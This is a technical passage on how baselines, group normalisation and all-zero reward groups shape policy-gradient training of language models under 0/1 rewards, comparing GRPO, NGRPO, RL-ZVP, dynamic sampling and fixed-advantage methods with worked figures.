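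Whether the off-task output gains probability also depends on the success rate. If the failed and off-task outcomes stay in a 7 to 1 ratio as the correct answer becomes more likely, the off-task output stops gaining once the correct answer's probability passes about 37%, because the correct answer then takes probability from both. At 60% correct, 35% failed and 5% off-task, the off-task output's log-probability falls by 0.099 and the failure's by 0.279. Rare off-task outputs therefore have the most room to grow at the expense of a common mistake early in training on hard prompts.

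These are the changes from the reward term alone when each outcome's logit can move independently. In a network, outcomes share parameters, so a step that makes one correct solution more likely also makes similar outputs more likely.

### The natural gradient

The factor pⱼ in the logit update is responsible for the unequal losses. It is a consequence of measuring the size of a step in logits. The *natural gradient* instead measures it by how much the policy's probabilities change, which in practice means multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. For a softmax over a fixed list, this cancels the factor pⱼ. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) writes the resulting update as a multiplication, which for a single choice is

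new pⱼ = pⱼ · exp(ηrⱼ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one again. Two outcomes with the same reward get the same factor, so they keep their ratio. In the example, the first-order changes in log-probability are +0.8 for the correct answer and −0.2 for each of the others. With a step size of 0.1, the failed attempt falls from 70% to 68.6% and the off-task output from 10% to 9.8%, a relative loss of 2.1% for both. It also makes no difference whether the failures are one outcome or seventy.

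The multiplicative rule is a discrete form of the *replicator equation* from evolutionary game theory, in which a type's share of a population grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average fitness. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that the natural gradient through a softmax gives this rule. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that plain gradient ascent on the logits is close to the replicator equation but not identical to it.

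Under the natural gradient, an output becomes less likely exactly when its reward is below average, but this is not always true under the plain gradient, as the off-task output in the example shows. GRPO and its relatives use the plain policy gradient, normally with an optimizer such as Adam. Such optimizers rescale each parameter's update based on its recent gradients, which does not turn the plain gradient into the natural gradient.

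### What a baseline changes in a finite sample

So far the baseline has cancelled because we averaged over all possible draws. A training run makes one draw at a time, and each update changes what the policy will sample next. Two baselines that give the same average update can therefore lead to different policies.

In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested whether subtracting a baseline affects learning only by lowering the variance of the updates, which is the usual reason for doing it. They used a *bandit*, a task that consists of a single choice, here among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The initial policy took the best action 0.6% of the time and the worst 88% of the time. They computed the baseline with the lowest variance, then raised or lowered it by ½. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so both shifts increase the variance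 by the same amount.

The two shifted baselines nevertheless led to different results over 15 runs each with the natural gradient. With the lower baseline, policies quickly settled on a single action, which in some runs was the second-best. With the higher baseline, every run ended at the best action, although sometimes more slowly. Even with the minimum-variance baseline, some runs settled on the wrong action.

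The baseline affects exploration through the sign of the weight, r − b. When the baseline is low, the weight is positive for most samples, so the update raises the probability of whatever the policy drew. The policy then draws it more often and raises its probability again. Chung and colleagues call this *committal* behaviour. A high baseline makes most weights negative, so the policy moves away from its recent choices and keeps exploring for longer.

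The clearest demonstration has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and a fixed baseline of −1. Subtracting the baseline gives a zero-reward sample a weight of +1 and a rewarded sample a weight of +2. On average, the better action still becomes more likely. But in 100 runs of 200 steps, the share of runs that got stuck on the zero-reward action rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%. Chung and colleagues prove that under the natural gradient, any fixed baseline below 0 leaves a positive probability of choosing the wrong action forever.

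A baseline of exactly 0 is the boundary case of this result. In the two-action problem, the worse action's reward of zero is then neutral, so drawing that action leaves the policy unchanged, while drawing the better one raises its probability. The policy can't move toward the worse action, but it learns only when it draws the better one. With a baseline between 0 and 1, drawing either action moves the policy toward the better one, because lowering the probability of one of two actions raises the other's.

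Without a baseline, the policy can still commit early to one of several rewarded actions, as it could to the action worth 0.7 in the three-action problem. With a 0/1 reward for maths, the equivalent would be a solution that reaches the right answer by a poor method. The trainer samples it first, reinforces it, and then samples it more often than solutions that use better methods. A group baseline doesn't prevent this either, because both kinds of solution receive a reward of 1.

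Chung and colleagues recommend *gap baselines*, which lie between the best reward and the second best, because they give positive weights only to the best outcomes. Under a 0/1 rule, the mean of a mixed group is a gap baseline because it always lies between 0 and 1.

It is less certain how much of this applies to language models. The strongest results concern the natural gradient, whose updates grow without limit as the sampled action becomes less likely. For the plain gradient in the two-action problem, Chung and colleagues prove that the policy eventually converges to the better action, but in their experiments some runs still stayed near the wrong action for a long time when the baseline was negative. They found the same pattern in a four-room maze with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Lower baselines made the policy deterministic sooner, and with the lowest one the agent got stuck without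 reaching any goal.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, proves that the natural gradient finds the best action when the baseline is the policy's own average reward. The paper attributes this to the baseline making updates less aggressive. Lower variance can't be the reason, because the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline.

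Neutral zeros can leave a policy stuck. Kumar and colleagues trained policies to bid in repeated auctions, where a policy that loses every auction earns exactly 0. If an update moves the bids below the winning threshold, the policy rarely wins, and REINFORCE without a baseline then receives mostly zeros and has almost nothing to learn from. In one set-up, a learned baseline markedly reduced the sudden drops in reward. In another, all three runs collapsed with or without the baseline, and limiting the size of each update prevented the collapse in both cases. The baseline therefore helps while the policy still wins sometimes, but the size of the updates mattered more.

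### Samples from an older policy

For the baseline to cancel, the samples must also come from the current policy. In practice, the trainer often reuses a batch for several updates or receives outputs from an older copy of the model. Training is then *off-policy*, and the baseline affects even the average update.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, give an exact account of this effect. Let μ be the policy that generated the samples, π the policy in training and c the baseline. Their Proposition 3.1 shows that REINFORCE, if it makes no correction for the age of the samples, minimizes the loss

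constant + R⁺ · KL(μ⁺‖π) − R⁻ · KL(μ⁻‖π) − c · KL(μ‖π)

KL(μ‖π) measures how far π has moved from μ and is 0 when they are equal. μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the distributions of positively and negatively rewarded samples, weighted by the size of their rewards, and R⁺ and R⁻ are the average amounts of positive and negative reward. With 0/1 rewards, R⁻ is 0 and the third term disappears. If there is also no baseline, then only the μ⁺ term still depends on π, and π learns to imitate the correct samples. A positive baseline also pushes π away from everything μ produces, right or wrong, while a negative baseline pulls π toward it. At π = μ, KL(μ‖π) is at its minimum, so the last term has no gradient for any c. This is why the baseline has no average effect on-policy, a familiar result.

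In the three-outcome example, suppose the samples still come from the old policy (0.2 correct, 0.7 failed and 0.1 off-task), while the current policy has improved to 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. Without a baseline, the average logit changes have shrunk to +0.02, −0.016 and −0.004, and they reach zero when the policy always answers correctly. With a baseline of 0.2, they are still +0.16, −0.14 and −0.02, exactly as at the start. These changes stay the same however rare failures become under the current policy, so the logits of the failures fall without limit.

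In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) derive the final policy that uncorrected training on old samples produces for a softmax over a fixed list of outputs. If the baseline is below the sampling policy's average reward, the final policy is at least as good as the sampling policy and keeps a wide range of outputs. If the baseline equals or exceeds that average, the range shrinks abruptly, usually to a single output. For example, if two answers are correct, a baseline at the average would leave only the one that the old policy sampled more often. The group mean is an estimate of this average, so using it as the baseline puts uncorrected training right at the threshold where the range shrinks. Arnal and colleagues therefore recommend a lower baseline for old data, arguing that a model has little to learn from failures it would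 no longer produce.

Two later analyses interpret the lower baseline similarly. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) rewrites the loss with this baseline as the usual loss plus a term that trains the policy to imitate the older policy's outputs. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, describe the lower baseline as pessimism, a standard precaution in learning from fixed data, where the learner rates options lower if the data barely cover them.

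Cao and colleagues also find that the group mean is the right baseline for old samples when the trainer includes the KL penalty in each output's reward before taking the mean. At the optimum of this combined objective, reward minus penalty is the same for every output, because a failed output has become less likely than under the reference model by just enough to offset its missing reward. The group mean then equals each output's score, so all advantages are 0 and training stops. Without a KL penalty, the optimum is generally stable only if the trainer reweights each whole output by how much more or less likely the current policy is to produce it than the policy that sampled it. These weights become extremely noisy for long outputs.

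Experiments by Le Roux and colleagues show that negative weights can destabilize training but can also improve accuracy. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on GSM8K with a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones and no baseline, sampling 16 outputs per question from the starting model. Plain REINFORCE improved at first, then collapsed as the model moved away from the starting model. By the end, most of its outputs lacked the required phrase that introduces the answer. Dropping all the incorrect samples kept training stable, but accuracy was substantially lower than with their own method, TOPR. TOPR keeps the full weight on correct samples and multiplies the weight on each incorrect one by the ratio π/μ, capped at 1, so the push against a mistake weakens as the model becomes less likely to produce it.

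Their −1/+1 rule with baseline c is the 0/1 rule with baseline (1 + c)/2 and a doubled scale. Setting c = −1 drops the incorrect samples and gives the 0/1 rule without a baseline. They therefore tested a neutral zero, and it was not the best setting. They varied the baseline on two sets of 50,000 samples, one with 10% correct outputs and the other with 50%, and measured the share of the total weight on the correct ones. Accuracy was highest when that share was around 10% to 20%. On the 0/1 scale, this means baselines of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for the first set and 0.8 to 0.9 for the second, well above the average reward in both cases.

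This looks like the opposite of what Arnal and colleagues advise. The ratio π/μ probably explains the difference. TOPR uses it to shrink the updates from mistakes that the model no longer makes, so a high baseline can't keep lowering their logits indefinitely. Arnal and colleagues analyse training without any such correction, where a low baseline is the only protection. GRPO is closer to TOPR here, because its probability ratios and clipping limit the update from each token of an old sample.

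### The weight of a zero under seven methods

The table compares the weight of a zero-reward sample in two groups of eight, one with two correct outputs and one with none. It assumes an average reward of 0.5 over the whole batch and a critic that predicts 0.25 for the prompt.

| Method | Weight in a mixed group | With 2 of 8 correct | In an all-zero group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 0 | 0 | 0 |
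| REINFORCE without baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | −k/(G − 1) | −0.29 | 0 |
| GRPO | −√(k/(G − k)) | −0.58 | 0 |
| Batch-wide baseline | −(average reward of the batch) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Learned critic | −(predicted reward) | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Fixed −1/+1 advantage | −1 | −1 | −1 |

*Rejection sampling* discards incorrect outputs and fine-tunes on the correct ones. With fresh samples and 0/1 rewards, its update differs from that of REINFORCE without a baseline only in scale, because rejection sampling averages over the k correct outputs while REINFORCE averages over all G outputs. *Don't Let Gains FADE* lists REINFORCE with a negative weight on failures, which fits −1/+1 rewards, but with 0/1 rewards that weight is 0.

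The sizes in the table are not directly comparable between methods because the methods also weight correct outputs differently. In the mixed group, a correct output has a weight of +1.73 under GRPO, +0.5 with the batch-wide baseline and +1 under the fixed rule. *AGPO* (2026) describes a version of the fixed rule that multiplies only the weight on correct outputs by an adjustable factor. When that factor is 1, the rule is equivalent to subtracting a constant baseline of 0.5 from 0/1 rewards and doubling the result.

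The last column separates methods that compare an output only with others for the same prompt from those that use a reference outside that group. If the model did well on other prompts, a batch-wide average can penalize a group whose rewards are all zero. *Back to Basics* describes a related baseline, the moving average of all rewards so far in training. On a hard prompt, such a baseline gives every failure a large negative weight, even if the model was expected to fail.

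A critic predicts the reward for each prompt, so it can account for the prompt's difficulty. Pan, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) point out in *ABC* that subtracting this prediction leaves the average gradient unchanged however poor the prediction is, though even a perfect prediction doesn't guarantee lower variance. When a whole batch scores 0, a critic that predicts a different reward still produces an update. Kumar and colleagues caution that such updates may not lead back to rewarded behaviour. In one of their failed runs, the critic also valued the intermediate steps of an auction, and it had ranked losing bids above winning ones.

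## What happens when every sample in the group scores zero?

If every output in a group scores 0, the mean is also 0, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards have no effect on the update. A wrong answer that would get an advantage of −2.65 in a group with seven correct answers therefore gets no penalty in a group with seven other wrong answers.

If the model solves a prompt with probability p and the samples are independent, all G of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G:

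| Solve rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 3% | <0.1% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.4% | <0.1% | <0.1% |

If a model can solve a prompt, but does so only 5% of the time, about two thirds of the groups of eight samples for that prompt will contain no success.

The failures in such a group can differ a lot. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) reports a group of eight outputs that all scored zero, from a model that could run code. Four outputs hit the 8,192-token limit without running any code, and a fifth was cut off after one failed call. The other three used all eight of their turns and settled on a flawed algorithm. The rewards didn't reflect these differences, and GRPO's update from the group was exactly zero.

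### What still changes the model on that prompt

The KL penalty, if used, still contributes to the gradient. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) splits GRPO's gradient into two terms, one weighted by the advantages and one for the KL penalty. Only the advantage term vanishes when every sample scores zero.

GRPO usually estimates the penalty for each token as ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its current probability. Differentiating this gives the token a weight of β(ρ − 1), where β is the strength of the penalty. A token that has become twice as likely as under the reference model gets a weight of −0.5β, and one that has become half as likely gets +β. The penalty therefore slightly lowers the probability of a failure that training has made more common, but it would do the same to a correct answer.

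If the trainer instead subtracts the KL penalty from each output's reward before taking the group's mean, the eight totals usually differ slightly. Dividing by their small standard deviation scales these differences up to advantages of ordinary size. Because β multiplies both the differences and the standard deviation, it cancels out, apart from the effect of the tiny constant in the denominator. A group with no correct answer then produces a full-size update toward the outputs that have drifted least from the reference model.

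Updates from other prompts can also change the solve rate on this one, because all prompts share the network's parameters. An update from an easier algebra problem may raise or lower the solve rate on a harder one. If the rate rises, the harder problem's next group may be mixed instead of all-zero. Optimizers such as Adam also carry over part of earlier updates, so even a batch made up entirely of all-zero groups can move the model slightly.

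### How common these groups are

Published figures often combine all-zero and all-correct groups, here called *unanimous*, because neither gives GRPO a learning signal. From the Big-Math solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculated that 59% of groups would be unanimous at G = 4, 44% at G = 8 and 17% at G = 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%. These rates describe a fixed Llama-3.1-8B model rather than a training run.

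Bay and Yearick treat 11.2% of the problems as unanimous at any group size, because the model solved them in none or all of its 64 attempts. This overstates the share, since a problem with a 1% solve rate has a 53% chance of producing no success in 64 attempts, and a larger group could still include one.

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 800 groups of four samples, logged while training Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K. All four samples were wrong in 54.75% of the groups and right in 14.5%, so 69.25% were unanimous. If every prompt had a solve rate of 25%, close to the model's starting accuracy, the formula would predict only 32% unanimous groups. The gap arises because prompts differ in difficulty. Two prompts with solve rates of 0% and 50% also average 25%, but 56% of their groups would be unanimous.

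They also report a rate of 90% for groups of two, based on 57.5% of prompts having a solve rate of 0 and 22.5% having a solve rate of 1. All these figures are consistent if they estimated each prompt's solve rate from just two outputs. In that case, 80% of the groups were actually unanimous, and many of the prompts with an estimated solve rate of 0 were probably solvable.

The share of unanimous groups changes during training. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, found that it ranged from about 30% to 99% of the prompts in a batch. All-zero groups are most common early in training and all-correct groups near the end. *What Broke & Why* recommends logging the unanimous share from the first step. Logging the two kinds separately would be more useful, since a high combined share can mean either that the model has mastered the prompts or that it can't solve any of them.

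Changing the prompt's wording can matter more than changing the algorithm. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model answered 0.08% of GSM8K questions correctly when given instructions but no examples. At that rate, training on 6,400 groups would have produced about 40 mixed ones. With three worked examples in the prompt, the model was right 18.3% of the time, and the paper estimates the share of mixed groups at 80%. Both estimates match the formula for groups of eight, which assumes that all prompts are equally hard, so the true shares were probably lower.

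### Do all-zero groups hold a model back?

Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-zero prompts and test performance. They compared a stronger and a weaker version of GRPO at several checkpoints and divided each version's test score by the higher score at that checkpoint.

This result can't show that all-zero groups cause poor performance, because a better model fails fewer prompts completely, so the share of all-zero prompts is itself close to a measure of accuracy. The two versions of GRPO may also differ in other ways that affect both this share and performance. Successive checkpoints of one run aren't independent, so the reported p < 0.001 overstates the significance.

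Zhang and colleagues ran a better test by reducing the share directly, with a method they call AERO. It samples eight outputs and, if all are wrong, draws two more at a time until one is right or the budget runs out. If a group remains unanimous, AERO replaces its mean reward with (c + 1)/(n + 2), where c is the number of correct outputs out of n. After eight failures this baseline is 0.1, so each failure's reward of zero is slightly below it.

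AERO lowered the share of all-zero prompts from 33.6% to 26.1% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 24.4% to 17.8% for one with 7 billion. Average accuracy rose from 34.0% to 34.5% (p = 0.28) for the smaller model and from 46.9% to 48.0% (p = 0.05) for the larger. These gains are small given the correlation of −0.86, but AERO also drops some wrong outputs from mixed groups, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of all-zero prompts. AERO's clearer benefit was that it needed about half the computation of GRPO.

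*Prompt replay* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its method reuses prompts that recently produced mixed groups, which greatly reduced the number of unanimous ones. The model improved faster at first, but standard training eventually caught up.

### Replacing the group

*Dynamic sampling* comes from DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), a variant of GRPO. The trainer samples a group for each prompt, discards groups whose samples all score the same, and draws more prompts until the batch is full of groups with mixed scores. The discarded groups would have added nothing to the update, so the gain comes from the mixed groups that replace them.

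If a share u of groups is unanimous, the trainer has to sample, on average, 1/(1 − u) groups for each one it keeps. That is 1.8 groups at the 44% calculated for Big-Math and 3.3 at the 69% that Nie and colleagues logged. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, dynamic sampling improved performance on the hardest prompts faster than GRPO or Dr. GRPO, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples.

How well dynamic sampling does against GRPO depends on whether the two are given the same number of updates or the same number of outputs. Le and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH and Qwen3-8B-Base on a harder set of problems. With the same number of updates as GRPO, and three to five times as many outputs, dynamic sampling raised the small model's average accuracy from 31.1% to 32.9% and made little difference to the large model's (49.6%, compared with 49.9% for GRPO). With the same number of outputs,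 and therefore far fewer updates, dynamic sampling scored 30.6% on the small model and 35.1% on the large one. The 8B model initially solved fewer than 5% of the problems in a batch, so dynamic sampling discarded most of the outputs it generated.

*Act Only When It Pays* avoids some of this wasted computation by predicting which prompts will be uninformative and skipping them before sampling. The prediction relies on the finding that a prompt that is uninformative in one pass through the data usually stays uninformative for the next few.

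None of these filters helps the model with a prompt it always fails. Another approach is to make success more likely. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) adds samples in which the model sees a rationale, and shows that these are more likely than extra ordinary samples to produce a success whenever the rationale raises the solve rate. For example, with eight ordinary samples at a 1% solve rate and eight guided ones at 30%, all 16 samples would fail 5% of the time, compared with 85% for 16 ordinary samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues for moving a prompt into the range where the model sometimes earns a reward.

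### Adding a success that nobody sampled

*NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the all-zero groups and gives their outputs a negative advantage. It adds one imaginary output with the maximum reward before computing the mean and standard deviation, which raises the mean above 0 and leaves the real outputs below it. The imaginary output has no text, so the update can't raise its probability.

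For 0/1 rewards, a group with k correct outputs out of G is then scored as if it had k + 1 out of G + 1. By the formulas derived earlier, a zero gets −√((k + 1)/(G − k)) and a correct output gets +√((G − k)/(k + 1)). For G = 8:

| Correct outputs (k) | Each zero, GRPO | Each zero, NGRPO | Each correct output, GRPO | Each correct output, NGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.35 | – | – |
| 1 | −0.38 | −0.53 | +2.65 | +1.87 |
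| 4 | −1 | −1.12 | +1 | +0.89 |
| 7 | −2.65 | −2.83 | +0.38 | +0.35 |

Nan and colleagues' worked figures are slightly smaller because they use the sample standard deviation. The real samples' advantages no longer sum to zero. In an all-zero group they are all negative and add up to −2.83. To limit this downward pressure, NGRPO also sets a tighter clipping limit on decreases in a token's probability (0.84 times its old value) than on increases (1.24 times).

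On AIME 2025, a competition test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 28.33 after training on MATH with GRPO, 30.27 with DAPO and 31.28 with NGRPO. Each score summarises the model's success over 1 to 256 attempts per problem. Most of NGRPO's gain over GRPO came from the imaginary output and the new clipping, which raised the score to 30.54 without all-zero groups. Including those groups added the other 0.74 points. On AMC, an easier test, they accounted for 1.7 of the 5.1 points gained.

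Penalizing failures more heavily lowered the AIME score. With two imaginary successes, each output in an all-zero group gets −0.5, and the score was 30.96. With four, each output gets −0.71, and the score fell to 28.85, which erased nearly all of the gain.

### Weighting tokens by entropy

Le and colleagues' method, RL-ZVP, keeps the usual advantages in mixed groups and replaces the zero advantages in unanimous groups with token-level weights. These weights depend on the *entropy* H of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when several tokens are about equally likely and near 0 when one token has almost all the probability.

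- In an all-correct group, a token gets +αH.
- In an all-zero group, it gets −α(Hmax − H), where Hmax is the highest entropy in that output.

With α = 0.1 and Hmax = 2, a token chosen at the most uncertain point gets 0, and one chosen with no uncertainty gets −0.2. The aim is to avoid penalizing the points where a failed solution might have taken a better direction.

RL-ZVP gives the heaviest weights to tokens whose logits they barely change. By the softmax rule from the previous section, the push on a sampled token's logit is the token's weight times one minus its probability, so at a probability of 0.99 only a hundredth of the weight takes effect. The method therefore pushes weakly on both the most and the least certain tokens, and most of its push goes to tokens of moderate uncertainty.

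Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 31.1% with GRPO to 33.9% for the 1.7B model and from 49.9% to 55.1% for the 8B model. Le and colleagues then removed parts of the method and tested the smaller model on three of the benchmarks:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RL-ZVP | 49.90 |
| Without all-zero groups | 47.75 |
| Without all-correct groups | 47.25 |
| +1 or −1 in unanimous groups, no entropy weighting | 46.88 |
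| GRPO | 46.79 |

Simply giving every output in a unanimous group +1 or −1 worked no better than ignoring those groups. The full method was also sensitive to α, scoring 46.78 at α = 0.05 and 45.81 at α = 0.3, both below GRPO.

Later tests of RL-ZVP give little evidence about whether it improves on GRPO. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) included it in a GRPO set-up that raised Qwen3.5-2B's average on language tasks from 45.3 to 47.5, but plain GRPO would probably have produced part of that gain. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained only on unanimous groups, and its average score was 3.2 points higher when it weighted tokens by a contrastive measure instead of entropy.

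### A fixed advantage of +1 or −1

The simplest remedy is to replace the group mean with a constant baseline. Nie and colleagues use the rule described earlier, an advantage of 2r − 1 (+1 if correct, −1 if wrong), which is equivalent, up to scale, to a baseline of 0.5.

They compared it with an advantage that they call DrGRPO. Unlike the original Dr. GRPO, it divides by the group's standard deviation, so in the terms used here it is GRPO's advantage. The main runs trained Qwen3.5-9B for 200 steps on GSM8K. Accuracy in per cent, with the number of runs in brackets:

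| Test | Group size | GRPO advantage | Fixed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 | 28.4 (7) | 73.8 (7) |
| GSM8K | 8 | 81.7 (7) | 85.8 (5) |
| MATH-500 | 4 | 31.8 (1) | 36.8 (1) |
| MATH-500 | 8 | 32.3 (3) | 29.3 (3) |

The untrained model scored 25.5% on GSM8K, so GRPO with groups of four barely improved it. The best GRPO run scored 30.6%, while the worst run with the fixed advantage scored 64.6%. With groups of eight, the fixed advantage's lead over GRPO shrank to 4.1 points, or 2.2 points excluding one fixed-advantage run that reached 93.6%. On MATH-500 with groups of eight, two of the three runs with the fixed advantage did much worse than every GRPO run.

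Nie and colleagues attribute the large gap to what they call *gradient starvation*. GRPO learns nothing from unanimous groups, while the fixed advantage learns from all of them. They prove that making the outputs of all-zero groups less likely raises the solve rate on average. A wrong output's log-probability gradient averages −∇p/(1 − p), where ∇p is the direction in which the solve rate p rises fastest. A weight of −1 flips the sign, so an all-zero group contributes +∇p/(1 − p) on average.

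Their best evidence is a third method, which gives each output in an all-zero group of four only −1/4. They calculate that its average update is smaller than GRPO's, yet the method scored 45.9%. The size of the average update therefore can't explain the ranking.

### Does starvation explain the gap?

Silent groups don't bias the group-mean estimator. Without division by σ, its advantage is (G − 1)/G times the leave-one-out advantage, whose average update is exactly ∇p. Over all groups, unanimous ones included, this gives

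average update = ((G − 1)/G) · ∇p

The average update equals the true gradient up to a constant. With a success rate of p = 0.05 and a group size of G = 8, about two thirds of the groups score all zeros and contribute nothing. The mixed groups contribute 2.6∇p each on average, so the average over all groups is 0.875∇p. Dividing by the group's standard deviation σ doesn't change the average direction for a prompt, so all-zero groups waste samples but don't push the model in the wrong direction.

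The fixed advantage has an average update of 2∇p, about 1.4 times the 1.425∇p that Nie and colleagues give for their GRPO version at p = 0.25 and G = 4. By their formulas, unanimous groups supply a share of (p^(G−1) + (1 − p)^(G−1))/2 of the fixed advantage's average update. This share is 22% for the same p and G and never exceeds half, although they claim that a method that ignores these groups loses most of the available signal when p is near 0.

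Something else must account for much of the 45-point gap. One possible reason, among several, is that the runs were short. The log shows 800 groups in 200 steps, which implies four groups per update, and 246 of the 800 were mixed. If the unanimous groups were distributed randomly, almost a quarter of the updates contained no mixed group. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might close part of the gap.

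The step size also differed. The fixed advantage gives every output a weight of size 1, while the root-mean-square weight in their GRPO version was about half that, counting the groups whose weights were all zero. An optimizer such as Adam would offset some of this difference, but they report only one learning rate, so it's unclear how GRPO would have done with a better one.

The comparison between group sizes has a similar problem. The runs with groups of eight also accumulated gradients over eight batches instead of four and capped outputs at 192 tokens instead of 256. If each batch held one group, as the log for groups of four suggests, every update used 64 outputs instead of 16. GRPO's jump from 28.4% to 81.7% therefore can't be attributed to fewer silent groups alone.

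Noise may matter most, and its effect depends on how similar the failures are. If all wrong answers to a prompt have the same gradient, each failure indicates the direction of improvement as clearly as a success does. In a one-parameter model of this case, with a success rate of p = 0.25 and a group size of G = 4, the mean of the fixed-advantage update is 3.5 times its standard deviation, compared with 1.4 times for GRPO. If every output is different, penalising each failure mostly adds noise. At p = 0.05, a baseline of 0.5 then gives about five times the variance of a baseline equal to p.

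A second test suggests that the failures in these runs were alike. The untrained model scored 25.5% in the main test, which takes the most likely token at each step and looks for the answer after a required marker. It scored 81.4% in the second test, which used 200 questions, random sampling and up to 512 tokens. Sampling alone is unlikely to triple a model's accuracy, so many of the failures in the main test were probably missing markers or unfinished answers. In the second test, the trained models scored 85.3% with GRPO and 93.2% with the fixed advantage, a gap of 8 points compared with 45 in the main test.

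A fixed penalty would correct a shared fault of this kind quickly, because every all-zero group would make the fault less likely. This would also fit the lack of a gain on MATH-500 with groups of eight, and Le and colleagues' finding that +1 and −1 in unanimous groups added almost nothing. This explanation is a guess, since Nie and colleagues didn't classify the failures or compare the fixed advantage with dynamic sampling. They also improved Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with the fixed advantage, but didn't train either model with GRPO for comparison.

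### Pushing down failures with nothing to raise

When GRPO ignores an all-zero group, it can't learn from what the failures have in common. Penalising the whole group uses that information, but it can also suppress useful features that the outputs share, such as fluent language or a sound first step. In a mixed group, the advantages sum to zero, so the updates to features shared by all eight outputs largely cancel out. In an all-zero group where every output has a weight of −1, the updates against those features add up.

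The group also contains no example of what the model should do instead. The probability taken from the sampled failures goes mainly to outputs that were already likely. If the model solves the prompt one time in a thousand, nearly all of those outputs are other failures. If the solve rate p is exactly 0, ∇p is also 0, and the update contains no information about the correct answer. Nie and colleagues saw no improvement in Qwen3.5-2B, which started and ended at 17.4%, and they attribute this to prompts that the model almost never solved.

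Training can also break down. Nan and colleagues tried an existing method that gives +0.1 to correct outputs and −1 to wrong ones. In one run, the number of fully solved questions fell sharply while wrong answers surged, and they found that larger penalties relative to the reward made training less stable. They also cite experiments by Xiong and colleagues in which REINFORCE degraded severely when it kept all-zero groups without normalizing the advantages. When it filtered those groups out, it came close to GRPO. But another run with the same +0.1 and −1 rewards stayed stable and slightly beat GRPO on AIME 2025.

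*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* gives more weight to prompts with few or no successes and finds this particularly helpful when training from scratch.

GRPO gives every sample in an all-zero group an advantage of zero, which protects the model from a faulty verifier. If the answer key for a problem is wrong, correct solutions score 0, and the group may be all-zero every time the prompt comes up. GRPO then does not penalize these solutions, whereas a fixed advantage of −1 would make them less likely on each pass through the data.

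## Do failed attempts and off-task outputs receive the same penalty?

Under 0/1 rewards, failed attempts and off-task outputs in the same group receive the same penalty. Their average penalties over a training run usually differ, because the penalty depends on how often the model solves a prompt, and a model may go off task more often on some prompts than on others. A designer can penalize off-task outputs more by scoring them below 0, but in a group-relative method this also changes the advantage of every failed attempt in the group and sometimes makes it positive.

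### One penalty within the group

The advantage depends only on the rewards, so a near miss and an irrelevant reply get the same penalty if both receive a reward of zero. In a group of eight with four correct answers, a solution with a sign error in its last line and a paragraph about the weather both get an advantage of −1.

GRPO divides each output's loss by its length, so an off-task output gets more weight per token than a failed solution only if it is shorter. A 1,000-token answer about the weather gets the same weight per token as a 1,000-token failed solution.

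### Different penalties across prompts

An off-task output gets a negative advantage only if at least one of the other seven outputs in its group earns a reward. If the model solves the prompt with probability p and the samples are independent, all seven score 0 with probability (1 − p)⁷. The table shows this probability and the average advantage of an off-task output over all groups of eight, including those where every output scores 0.

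| Solve rate p | No rewarded sibling | Average advantage, GRPO | Average advantage, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 48% | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| 50% | 0.8% | −0.93 | −0.44 |
| 90% | <0.001% | −2.09 | −0.79 |

GRPO penalizes the same irrelevant reply about 80 times as heavily on the easiest of these prompts as on the hardest. On any given prompt, it would penalize a failed attempt as much as an irrelevant reply, so any difference in penalty between the two kinds of output comes from which prompts they occur on.

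Suppose a model solves a hard prompt 1% of the time and goes off task 30% of the time, while it solves an easy prompt 90% of the time and goes off task 1% of the time. A group for the hard prompt contains 2.4 off-task outputs on average, and their GRPO advantages add up to −0.06 on average. A group for the easy prompt contains only 0.08 off-task outputs on average, but their advantages add up to −0.17 on average. The easy prompt therefore discourages off-task outputs almost three times as strongly, although they are thirty times rarer there.

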